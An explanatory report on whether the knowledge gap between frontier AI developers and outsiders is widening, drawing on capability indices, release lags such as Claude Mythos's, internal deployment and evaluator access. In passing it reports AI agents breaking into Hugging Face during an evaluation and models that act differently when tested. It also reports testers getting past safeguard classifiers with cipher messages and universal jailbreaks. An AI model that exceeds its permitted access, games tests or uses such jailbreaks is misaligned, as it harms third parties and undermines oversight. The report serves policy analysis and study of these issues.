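# Is the knowledge gap between frontier AI developers and outsiders widening or narrowing?

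## What developers know that outsiders do not, and how a gap can be measured

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They sell access to some of these models but keep much to themselves, including their training data, many of the tests they ran, and models they have not released. An outsider to such a company is anyone it does not employ, such as a government tester, a university researcher or a customer. The knowledge gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and practices and what a given kind of outsider can know about them.

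According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, companies limit what they share about training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and make their models more secure, but this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders can't fill the gap by repeating the work, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They are mostly left with what a company tells them and what they can learn by testing its models.

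### Four kinds of knowledge

Outsiders are best informed about what a model can do, because anyone with an account can give a released model a task and look at the result. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's safety restrictions can hide a model's strongest abilities, and that query limits can leave testers with too few results to draw sound statistical conclusions. The developer can lift both restrictions for its own staff. It may also have stronger models to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any publicly available model.

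It is harder for outsiders to learn how a model was made, including its training data, the amount of computation used and the methods, because testing the finished product reveals little of this. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and some of its architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on estimates, some more certain than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels its estimate of the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative", but labels its estimate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) from the Chinese company Moonshot, "confident". These details matter for safety as well as trade. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring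 dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, but outsiders who do not know what went into the data cannot tell whether a developer did this.

A third kind of knowledge is about the model's behavior and safeguards, including the faults that appeared during development, the model's tendency to mislead or to resist instructions, and the strength of the filters and monitors around it. Developers usually know more about these than outsiders do, but not always. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful use to two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found ways past the classifiers that the companies had not known about, including messages in cipher and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request.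 The companies then used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

Outsiders can see least about how companies use their own models internally. Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) focuses on tasks that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as engineering new models, generating training data, running evaluations and safety research. It proposes that developers disclose how long the models work without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Companies have volunteered less than this. OpenAI has mentioned that its research team used Codex, its coding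 system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has disclosed that its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regard this as different in kind from ordinary commercial secrecy. Regulators can follow up on the signals a public release generates, but internal deployment generates none, so they cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, let alone what those systems can do.

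### What the developers do not know either

Developers also lack some of the knowledge that outsiders lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates gaps in scientific understanding from information that companies withhold. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will develop in training, and often they cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. They cannot give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harm, as equipment makers in older safety-critical industries often must. Their pre-release tests are also a poor guide to what happens after release. In one experiment, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable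 models, so a developer looking only at the scores would have missed the problem.

Disclosure laws cannot fix ignorance that developers and outsiders share, and such ignorance is not a knowledge gap. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, illustrates the difference with COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are obscure because its maker claims them as a trade secret, and a court order could fix that. Recent frontier models, by contrast, can behave differently under test than elsewhere, and in Rost's view full access to their parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. Rost alone rated the six governance arrangements in the paper and offers the resulting pattern as a hypothesis, but the distinction does not depend on the ratings.

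The gap can widen without outsiders noticing, which makes it hard to track. If a developer discovered tomorrow how to read a model's intentions from its internal workings and told nobody, outsiders would know as much as they do today, but the gap would be wider. A gap of zero isn't necessarily reassuring either, because a company that never tests for some danger knows no more about it than the public does.

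### The gap depends on the outsider

Vetted evaluators are organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models by agreement with the developer, often before release. Charnock and colleagues identify three things that determine how much these evaluators can learn: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from black-box, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, through grey-box, with a partial view of the internals, to white-box, where the evaluator can inspect everything and retrain the model on new examples. Time can be the tightest limit. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

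Government bodies include the two testing institutes and regulators, to whom developers must send certain confidential reports under laws such as California's SB 53. Academics work mostly with released products and open-weight models, and often lack the computing power to study training methods as company researchers can. Rival AI companies have the money and staff to rediscover a good deal, but no right to see each other's confidential filings. On the measure explained in the next part, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The public has the products, the press and whatever developers choose to publish.

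The gap can narrow for one of these groups while it widens for another. Suppose a company judges its newest model too dangerous to sell and gives it to a government institute for testing. The institute gains knowledge, but university researchers are further behind the company than if they had been able to try the model on its release. Reporting rules can have a similar effect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that independent auditors give their full reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and give everyone else summaries or redacted versions. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. If the audit is strong enough, this arrangement could greatly narrow the regulator's gap while barely changing the public's.

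Anything a developer publishes also reaches its rivals. A developer that published how it divides its computing power between internal work and customers would help safety researchers judge how fast it is automating its own research, but it would also show competitors its strategy and might prompt them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues, writing on internal deployment, suggest telling auditors and regulators immediately which family a model belongs to and telling the public after a short delay. Publication is also less useful to outsiders than being able to check a company's claims themselves. Brundage and colleagues stress that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

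### Months and capability points

Of the four kinds of knowledge, capability comes closest to having a common measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score for each model. A combined score is necessary because benchmarks saturate, meaning that strong models all eventually score close to 100 per cent and the test can no longer distinguish them. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so Epoch AI can use these overlaps to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others. Models that do well on harder tests get higher scores.

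For each benchmark Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores. In its usual form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a the steepness with which scores rise as capability rises. When C equals D, the model can expect half marks. The fitting procedure estimates all these quantities together from the whole collection of results. Its output has no natural zero, so the organisation fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 means nothing by itself; the information lies in the differences. In theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though its practical effects need not be equal. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled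 person would need, that a model completes half the time.

The scores move a little as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in a table that Epoch AI compiled for an analysis ending in May 2026 and 161.7 in a later one. The model had not changed, but the shift equals about two months of frontier progress. Developers can also train their models to do well on famous tests. The more serious limit is that a model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score, which tends to exclude models that companies have not released. An ECI comparison therefore covers only models with enough public results, and a developer's lead may be larger than it shows. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the paper that sets out the method, although Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

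On such a scale, a gap can be measured in points or in months. The gap in points is the difference between the leading model's score and that of the best model available to some group of outsiders on the same day. The gap in months is the time since the leading score was what the outsiders' best score is now. If progress is steady, the gap in points equals the pace of progress multiplied by the gap in months.

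At 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, a four-month lag is 5 points. The table shows three things that could happen if the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

| Frontier pace | What outsiders manage | Gap in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | Starting position | 4 | 5 |
| 30 points a year | They stay four months behind | 4 | 10 |
| 30 points a year | They stay 5 points behind | 2 | 5 |
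| 30 points a year | They cut the lag to three months | 3 | 7.5 |

If outsiders stay four months behind, the gap in points doubles. If they stay 5 points behind, the gap in months halves. In the last row, the gap has shrunk by a month but grown by 2.5 points, so one person could correctly report that it is narrowing and another that it is widening.

Something close to this doubling has happened. Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and a later estimate gives 14 a year since September 2024. A steady four-month lag would have meant a gap of less than 3 points at the earlier pace and about 5 at the later one.

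For open-weight models in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. The arithmetic above would predict a gap of 5 points for that lag. Much of the discrepancy seems to come from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those trials. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, which at 15 points a year is 7.5 points. The lag in months therefore depends on how loosely one defines a tie, as well as on the pace of progress.

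Months are the better unit for someone who needs time to prepare, such as a software company that wants to fix its products before a dangerous capability spreads. Points are more useful for judging how well tests on an available model can substitute for tests on the developer's best one. Using the rough equivalence with METR's time horizon, a 5-point gap would mean that the stronger model could handle tasks about twice as long, and a 10-point gap would mean tasks about four times as long.

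The other kinds of knowledge have no such scale, only ranked levels. Charnock and colleagues, in their work on evaluators, define three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. These levels can show whether outsiders have moved up, but not how much more there is to know inside the company by then, and the gap depends on both.

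The gap matters for safety rules because whoever knows more about the models has the stronger claim to define good practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and defines that by current best practice or the state of the art, so developers help set the standard they must meet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal law, OpenAI concedes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and it wants CAISI to help close that gap. OpenAI also says that democratic governments must determine the rules, but under its plan CAISI would evaluate the strongest models and recommend safeguards without any power to block a release. If the evaluation missed its deadline, a developer could go ahead without penalty.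 The company would still decide whether to deploy, and a government body that knew much less would find it hard to argue that the decision was wrong.

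## Three views on where the gap is heading

Observers disagree about whether the knowledge gap between frontier AI companies and outsiders is growing. Some expect the companies to keep their best models for themselves while outsiders fall further behind. Others think no lead lasts, because rivals copy whatever works and companies need the revenue from releases. A third group thinks the answer depends on the outsider, since a few governments, large firms and vetted testers know more than they used to and everyone else knows less. Each of the three arguments below combines points made by several people, and no single author defends all of it.

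### The gap is widening

This argument starts from what a model is worth to the company that built it.

1. The strongest models are becoming able to do the work of AI researchers, so a company can use them to build their successors.
2. As they get better at this, a model earns its developer more inside the company than on sale.
3. Each release costs the developer more than the last, in work, in political trouble and in help to competitors.
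4. A developer that wants to win the race will therefore release its best models later, or not at all.
5. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model after its release.

Therefore the difference between what developers know and what outsiders know will grow.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued for the first two premises from the price of labour. AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable staff. If its models could do their work, the company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access could look small by comparison. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which whoever has the best automated researchers uses them to get further ahead. They add that secrecy helps a company in such a race, because competitors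 cannot use a model they cannot buy and may feel less pressure to match it if they do not know how good it is.

Stix and colleagues also cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but it uses "winner takes all" to describe the economics of serving customers, which doesn't support this argument. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, so the leader can quickly supply a large market and leave little for the runner-up. A company in that position should sell to as many people as it can. It has a reason to hold back its models only if they speed up its own research by a large amount.

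There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same month that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to soon.

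The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives the fullest account of why releasing models is becoming more burdensome. A company has to build classifiers to catch misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model on tasks that matter to customers but don't help its own research, such as making animated videos or designing PowerPoint slides. This work slows development of the next model. Patel expects the political risk to rise too. He thinks AI that can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish is probably only a year or two away. Once each release visibly threatens another group of workers, companies may fear a backlash from the public or the government, which they could avoid by keeping new models internal. Releasing also becomes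 less attractive to a company that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of today's model.

Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build a successor. If companies took that larger set of problems seriously, many of the safeguards would exist before they considered a release, and their cost would hardly count against releasing. Patel's prediction assumes that companies will neglect safety when they use models internally, which is why he wants a rule against building on a model that the public cannot yet use. Models might also do a good share of the remaining work, since much of it is software engineering.

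Acharya and Delaney argue in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that a company with a model that can speed up research has little reason to sell it to its competitors. At the time, Google was already generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and it encouraged its engineers to use a coding assistant that was trained on Google's own data and not for sale. OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and would not release it for months. They expected the incentive to withhold models to grow as models approached human level at technical tasks, until some important systems never reached the public.

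Acharya and Delaney worry most about the effect on politics. Policymakers would keep debating chatbots and deepfakes, which they can see, while the systems most useful for cyberattacks, bioweapon design and further AI research would stay inside the companies, hidden from officials and outside auditors. Acharya and Delaney think some secrecy is good for safety, because companies use the months before a release to test and refine a model, but they object that nobody outside knows what happens in those months.

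Fear that the models are unsafe has since become another reason to hold them back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and give no measurements, so outsiders cannot check how large the difference is. Staff were also debating whether to train new models at all, and if a company stopped, its internal lead would stop growing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

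Patel's second argument does not depend on what companies want, and it would hold even if they kept releasing as promptly as they do now. When progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger difference in capability, as in the earlier example of a four-month lag.

When Apollo Research made its case in April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for a trend was thin, which they blamed on the lack of public information about internal deployment. They had a handful of cases, including GPT-4, which OpenAI kept for months before releasing, and a test-writing tool that Meta used only on its own Facebook and Instagram platforms. Their clearest example of a company that means to stay closed is Safe Superintelligence, whose declared goal is to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. They infer that any earlier models it builds would very likely never leave the company.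 But Safe Superintelligence is a small firm with an unusual plan, so it is weak evidence about companies that depend on selling models.

### The gap is narrowing

The opposite argument starts from the difficulty of keeping anything secret in a crowded industry.

1. A company takes the lead through a research advance, which it puts into a model that it sells.
2. Rivals work out what the advance was, reproduce it and catch up, and they take less time with each round.
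3. A company that holds back a strong model loses revenue and customers to those rivals, so it cannot wait long.
4. New laws and agreements give some outsiders information about models that the public cannot use.

Therefore other people will find out what a developer knows sooner than they used to.

The first two premises come from a paper by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of large language models into three eras. Early models competed on simple questions and short programming problems, the next generation on hard reasoning, and today's on long tasks that need tools, such as software engineering and online research. Each era begins when one laboratory completes promising research, trains an impressive model, releases it and jumps ahead. Other laboratories then identify the key advances and build them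 into their own models.

Reasoning models followed this pattern. OpenAI opened the era in September 2024 with o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came much closer to OpenAI's than the first serious open models had come to the leaders of the early era. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this kind of copying quicker. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. They think all secrets get out eventually and only the timing is uncertain.

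This is a good argument about models that companies sell. In the cycle Cloutier and colleagues describe, copying begins after the leading laboratory has deployed its model at scale, because rivals need something to study and outputs to distill. If a laboratory used its discovery only internally, as Patel fears, the cycle would stall after its first stage, at least until an employee left for a competitor or revealed it. Patel can therefore accept everything SemiAnalysis found about past releases and still expect the gap to widen, because he doubts that the releases will continue.

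Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real work. At SemiAnalysis they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their own combined test. They also consider the objection that open models seem to catch up faster only because American companies now spend longer on safety testing before release. They reply that such delays are not new, since OpenAI also held GPT-4 for months after training it. Even if open models do catch up, outsiders can learn from them what models of that strength can do, but not how Anthropic supervises the agents that work on its code.

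In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, asked how many months into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would from a job at a frontier company. His median guess was two and a half. He thinks employees' greatest advantage is knowing how companies train their models to behave well and how they deal with the faults that turn up.

Secret algorithms matter less, because the ones relevant to safety have largely become public. For example, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them. Employees also know little about other companies' secrets and don't know all of their own company's. Buck qualifies his estimate by noting that he talks to company researchers all the time and hears the gossip,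 so most outsiders are further behind than he is.

He expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term because competition was forcing companies to release models soon after finishing them. The pace of releases fits this. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era and every 213 days in the first.

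AI companies also have a financial reason to release their best models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* points out that withholding them would probably destroy the companies' income from developers who pay by use, just as the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of withholding models in an interview and said he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands.

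Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back for several months and had probably given up much of its lead over competitors by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter scornful of the company. That supports the premise that a company loses ground by waiting, but it also shows that a company can choose to wait anyway. Anthropic went public in November, and by the end of that month it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News. It had not stopped selling models, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

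Buck and the Big Technology article also disagree about what kind of market produces secrecy. Buck thinks that competition forces companies to release their models, and that secrecy will return if one company pulls well ahead. The Big Technology article argues nearly the opposite. A company with a long lead can sell its model at a high markup, so it does. In a close race, model prices fall, and a company with a slim lead may do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match. They differ because they assume different motives for the leader. Big Technology has in mind a company that wants profits from software, and Buck one whose models are speeding up its own research. If Buck is right about the motive, today's competition helps outsiders but may not last.

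Outsiders would also learn less if companies released products instead of models. Buck's example is DeepResearch, OpenAI's tool for producing research reports, whose users cannot be sure what the underlying model is doing. A company could release such products every month without outsiders learning much about the models behind them.

The fourth premise does not depend on releases. California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research is an early result of this kind of access. It concerns internal deployment, which outsiders can see least.

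Amodei thinks other companies will follow, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's influence, and he accepts that competition can also lower standards.

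Selling shares also creates legal obligations. In October Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches treats the later publicity about the delay as marketing, but believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Buck does not expect the gap to keep narrowing. If AI starts to speed up research a great deal, he expects the leading company to delay its releases and the gossip to stop, just when two months of inside knowledge is worth most. Someone who shares his view could accept every measurement that shows the gap narrowing today and still expect Patel to be right eventually.

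### The gap is closing for a few and opening for the rest

The remaining position concerns who gets access to the strongest models and who decides.

1. The strongest models can help people attack computer systems, so companies and governments treat access to them as a matter of security.
2. A small number of officials and executives settle such matters, often by criteria that outsiders cannot see.
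3. They give early or fuller access to some governments, large firms and vetted testers.
4. Everyone else gets a weaker model, or the same one later, and cannot check what the approved outsiders have learned.

Therefore the gap closes for the approved outsiders and widens for the others.

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls this process securitisation in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In security studies, the term means recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that a narrow circle can deal with it without the usual political debate and disclosure. Her main example dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class for general use. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, citing among other reasons a possible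 way around the model's safeguards. Because the order was difficult to comply with, Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. Hurel points out that users in allied countries learned they could lose a frontier model overnight. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary arrangement to see the strongest models before anyone else.

Companies began choosing which outsiders could use their strongest models before the government did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software instead of releasing it generally, as Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their software before similarly strong models became available to everyone, including criminals. The partners included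 Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raised the question of who benefits when a handful of companies that already dominate the industry get access to the strongest models.

The US government soon became involved in choosing the partners too. *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, an opinion piece from Tech Trenches, describes how OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in June to reportedly about twenty organisations, after the government had approved each one. Altman said this should not become the norm.

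Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for graded access, such as vetting experts before they receive a model without guardrails, but she objects that nobody has published the rules. She asks who sets the tiers, on what criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Even some security researchers who have access complain that they do not understand what kind they have. She also reports that companies are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. If this is a general pattern, the outsiders who learn most will tend to be those with the least power over the company.

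The American government is an exception, because it has a great deal of power over these companies and is getting more access. Hurel attributes this partly to the lack of a common standard, which leaves each company to negotiate alone. A company that Washington has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, is badly placed to refuse a voluntary request. Companies that agree can also gain Washington's trust, which gives them an advantage in winning government contracts. Other governments can't offer or threaten as much.

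Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Hurel expects more countries to prefer open models if the United States keeps restricting closed ones. Those restrictions could help the open-weight developers that SemiAnalysis credits with closing the gap, though more users alone will not make a model stronger.

Whether ordinary outsiders have lost anything depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. If Anthropic had been ready to release Mythos Preview to everybody, the restriction left everyone but the fifty partners worse off. If it would otherwise have kept the model internal, the partners gained and nobody else lost anything. Fable 5 came out about two months after Project Glasswing began, and Hurel describes Anthropic's approach as closer to a phased release, a practice she traces to OpenAI's handling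 of GPT-2 in 2019. A short wait followed by full access is hard to call a widening gap. The argument that the gap is widening holds only if the waits are getting longer or some outsiders never get the stronger model.

The approved outsiders do not all learn the same things. A bank or software company in Project Glasswing learns what the model can do to its own code, but not how Anthropic trained the model or how Anthropic's staff use it, which an embedded evaluator might learn. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety work, and that no one outside can check. An embedded reviewer could perhaps check, but the public would then have to rely on that reviewer and on whatever the company allowed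 the reviewer to publish.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about the future, which present evidence can't settle. The rest depends on facts, and the main ones are below.

1. Are companies waiting longer before they release their models, and how much stronger are the models they keep? Patel expects both the delay and the difference in capability to grow, while Buck expected delays to shorten for the time being. One long wait for an unusually dangerous model proves little. Longer waits at several companies would count in Patel's favour.

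2. Do open-weight models still catch up as quickly as SemiAnalysis found, on real work as well as on public tests? If they do, it also matters how much their weights reveal about closed models of similar strength.

3. Are developers publishing more or less about how they build and test their models? Stix and colleagues predict that companies in a race will go quiet, while Amodei describes an industry in which companies publish safety techniques and others adopt them. Both could be right, if companies publish their safety techniques and keep their training methods secret.

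4. What could the evaluators whom the companies let in actually see, and what were they free to say afterwards? An evaluator who sees everything and can publish nothing narrows only their own gap.

5. Can an outsider without a special agreement still test the strongest models on sale? High prices, safeguards that block legitimate research and tests that have become too easy could all prevent it, even if companies released every model on the day they finished it.

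6. What do governments learn about unreleased models, and do they learn it before the companies start relying on them? Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that American policymakers were flying blind. Reporting laws may have changed that, but if the useful information goes only to Washington, Hurel's account will fit the facts better than a general narrowing.

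## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

AI companies have long kept new models private for a time before release, and the dispute is over whether that period is getting longer. In early 2025, a commenter on an AI safety forum doubted that it was, and read the trend so far as neutral or towards shorter periods of internal-only use. The dates then known were too imprecise to settle the question. Amodei had just said that Anthropic trained "Sonnet" nine to twelve months earlier, but he didn't make clear which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet he meant. Anthropic would have held the version released in June 2024 for two to five months, or the one released that October for six to nine. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after finishing pretraining, the first long stage of training.

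Anthropic held back a model at about the same time, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In the summer of 2022 the company had just finished training the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to keep testing it internally because he did not want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Patel and Apollo Research have in mind a different motive for holding models back, which is to use them for AI research, but caution was delaying releases well before models could do that usefully.

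OpenAI's mathematics model of July 2025, which Acharya and Delaney cite, is a slightly different case because the company announced its gold-medal result without releasing the model. Outsiders knew how well it had done in one competition but could not test it on anything else.

A few famous models can't show a trend, and these counts mostly start at the end of training because that is the date people knew. The date when staff begin to rely on a model matters more. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised the safety policies of the time for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars and children's toys, but an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an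 evaluation. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible.

### Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026

Claude Mythos is the best-documented recent case. Most Anthropic employees got an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing on 7 April, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. The Glasswing partners waited about six weeks longer than the staff, and the public about three and a half months longer. Amodei also gave the dates as February and June in the October post that Tech Trenches quotes.

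Fable 5 differed slightly from the model Anthropic's staff had been using. fasterplease's *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* describes it as a deliberately constrained version of Mythos. Users who ask it about hacking or biological weapons get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. So after June the public was still waiting for the newer model's answers on those subjects, which are the ones an outside safety researcher would most want to test.

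The public then lost access to Fable 5 under the US government's order. A week later, thezvi reported in *AI #173* that it was still offline. The gap between staff and public had widened again, although nobody had trained a new model.

Anthropic measures its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Based on a by-eye reading of Anthropic's graph, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* puts Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold while it was restricting Mythos, did not close the gap. Anthropic estimates that it was about 1 point above the company's old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points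 above.

However, the jump may not appear on Epoch AI's index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on that index's existing trend, although Epoch AI had not published an official score. AECI may differ because it includes extra internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The waits for GPT-4, Sonnet and Mythos look like this side by side:

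| Model | Count starts | Public release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, 9 to 12 months before early 2025 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos | Wide internal use, late February 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | About 3.5 months |

Of the two models with a firm start date, Mythos had the shorter wait, but its count starts when staff could first use it. GPT-4's count starts at the end of pretraining, and starting there for Mythos would lengthen its wait. The table gives no good reason to think that the release lag in months has grown or shrunk since 2022.

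### Scores inside and outside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on internal data from Anthropic and includes a chart of AECI scores for the company's public models and for snapshots of its internal ones. The chart is more useful than the older cases because METR dated each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which is close to the start of the release lag as defined here.

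The chart covers three recent models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR also lists a model called Unreleased 2022. The date fits the first Claude, which Anthropic held back that summer, but the codename isn't enough to identify the model.

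Leaving out Anthropic's unreleased models makes its progress look slower than it is. The technical report for Haiku 5.5 put the recent speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of 24 November that argues for restricting the internal use of unreleased models, turned the chart into a single number. He took the gap between internal and public capability on each day from late February, when the early version of Mythos Preview appeared, to late September, when Model 4 did, and averaged the results. Written out, the calculation is

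average gap = (1/N) × Σ (I_t − P_t)

where N is the number of days, I_t is the score of the best model in wide internal use on day t, and P_t is the score of the best model that the public could use that day. The answer is about 5 AECI points. It rises to 5.4 if the calculation allows for the time when Fable 5 was unavailable, because on those days the public had to fall back on a weaker model. Another variant gives 4.5.

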